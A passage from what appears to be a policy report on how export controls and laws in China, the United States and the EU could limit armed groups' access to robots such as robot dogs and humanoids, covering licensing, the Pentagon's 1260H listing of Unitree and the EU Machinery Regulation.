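Chinese export rules could reach more buyers than any other country's. Chinese manufacturers shipped over 90% of the world's four-legged robots in 2025, and the six best-selling humanoid brands that year were all Chinese, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, China exported robot products worth 11.32 billion yuan to 148 countries and other markets. That figure includes many kinds of robot, but it gives an idea of how many customs offices and resellers a licence system would have to deal with.

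Requiring a licence for heavy, fast or long-range robots might delay a group that needed them. It would do little about small consumer models, which officials would probably exempt to avoid blocking harmless trade, much as China has eased its rules on common drones. The licence would also need conditions on resale, as with drones.

The United States has more influence over components. Unitree warns in its prospectus that export controls could disrupt its supply of imported parts, according to DealStreetAsia's *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO*. But a chip ban would slow production for every customer, while an armed group that needed five computers could still buy them from a reseller. It would also encourage Chinese companies to make their own chips, which would reduce US influence later.

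Controls on knowledge tend to come too late to stop it from spreading. *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations that the US military had helped to fund. Once engineers can read how a design works, an export rule can slow the sale of finished machines but can't make the design secret again.

### What the law covered in late 2026

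Laws against murder, terrorism and illegal explosives already cover an attack with a robot in the United States, the EU and China, because attacking people is illegal whatever tool the attacker uses. Prosecutors can act after an attack, or earlier if they can prove a plot. The gaps are in what the law requires of manufacturers and sellers before prosecutors can act.

In the United States, sanctions law bans supplying designated terrorist organisations with robots or anything else. A 2018 aviation law bans flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached without the regulator's permission, but it covers only aircraft. In 2025, Perlo and colleagues found it unclear which American agency would oversee robots other than self-driving vehicles.

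Washington has since concentrated on Chinese companies. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities to its list of Chinese military companies, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military* (2026). Unitree was among them. The listing doesn't impose immediate sanctions, but it bars the Defense Department from contracting with the company from 30 June 2026 and from buying its products indirectly a year later (The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). It would not affect an armed group buying from a dealer.

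In March 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, proposed extending the FCC's list of risky equipment to internet-connected ground robots, according to WireScreen's *Humanoid Robotics Intelligence*. This could help prevent foreign manufacturers from spying through the robots or taking control of them remotely. But like the American limits on drones, it would do little to stop armed groups from buying robots outside the United States.

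The EU has the most detailed rules for robots, written mostly to prevent accidents. Its Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023, is due to replace the older machinery rules in January 2027. It requires that a machine not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space", which could encourage manufacturers to add independent safety layers. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software from tampering and make the machine record changes to that software, which comes close to requiring signed firmware and logs.

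The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep data on a robot's safety decisions for a year, while the EU's AI Act requires at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call this contradictory, but a company could probably satisfy both by keeping the data for a year, unless privacy law required it to delete some sooner. The bigger problem is that testing laboratories are used to checking materials and locks, and few have the expertise to judge a robot that learns. Perlo and colleagues want national bodies to certify such robots before the public can use them. An armed group could ignore the certificate, but certification would make it more likely that any robot the group obtained had safety limits built in.

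Chinese law matters most for supply, but Perlo and colleagues did not examine it. Under China's Export Control Law of 2020, exporters need a licence even for goods not on a control list if they know, or should know, that someone may use them for terrorism. The rule covers robot dogs as well as drones, whichever AI model the buyer installs. But it works only if the exporter has reason to be suspicious, and a company that sells through online shops and foreign dealers may never learn who the final buyer is.
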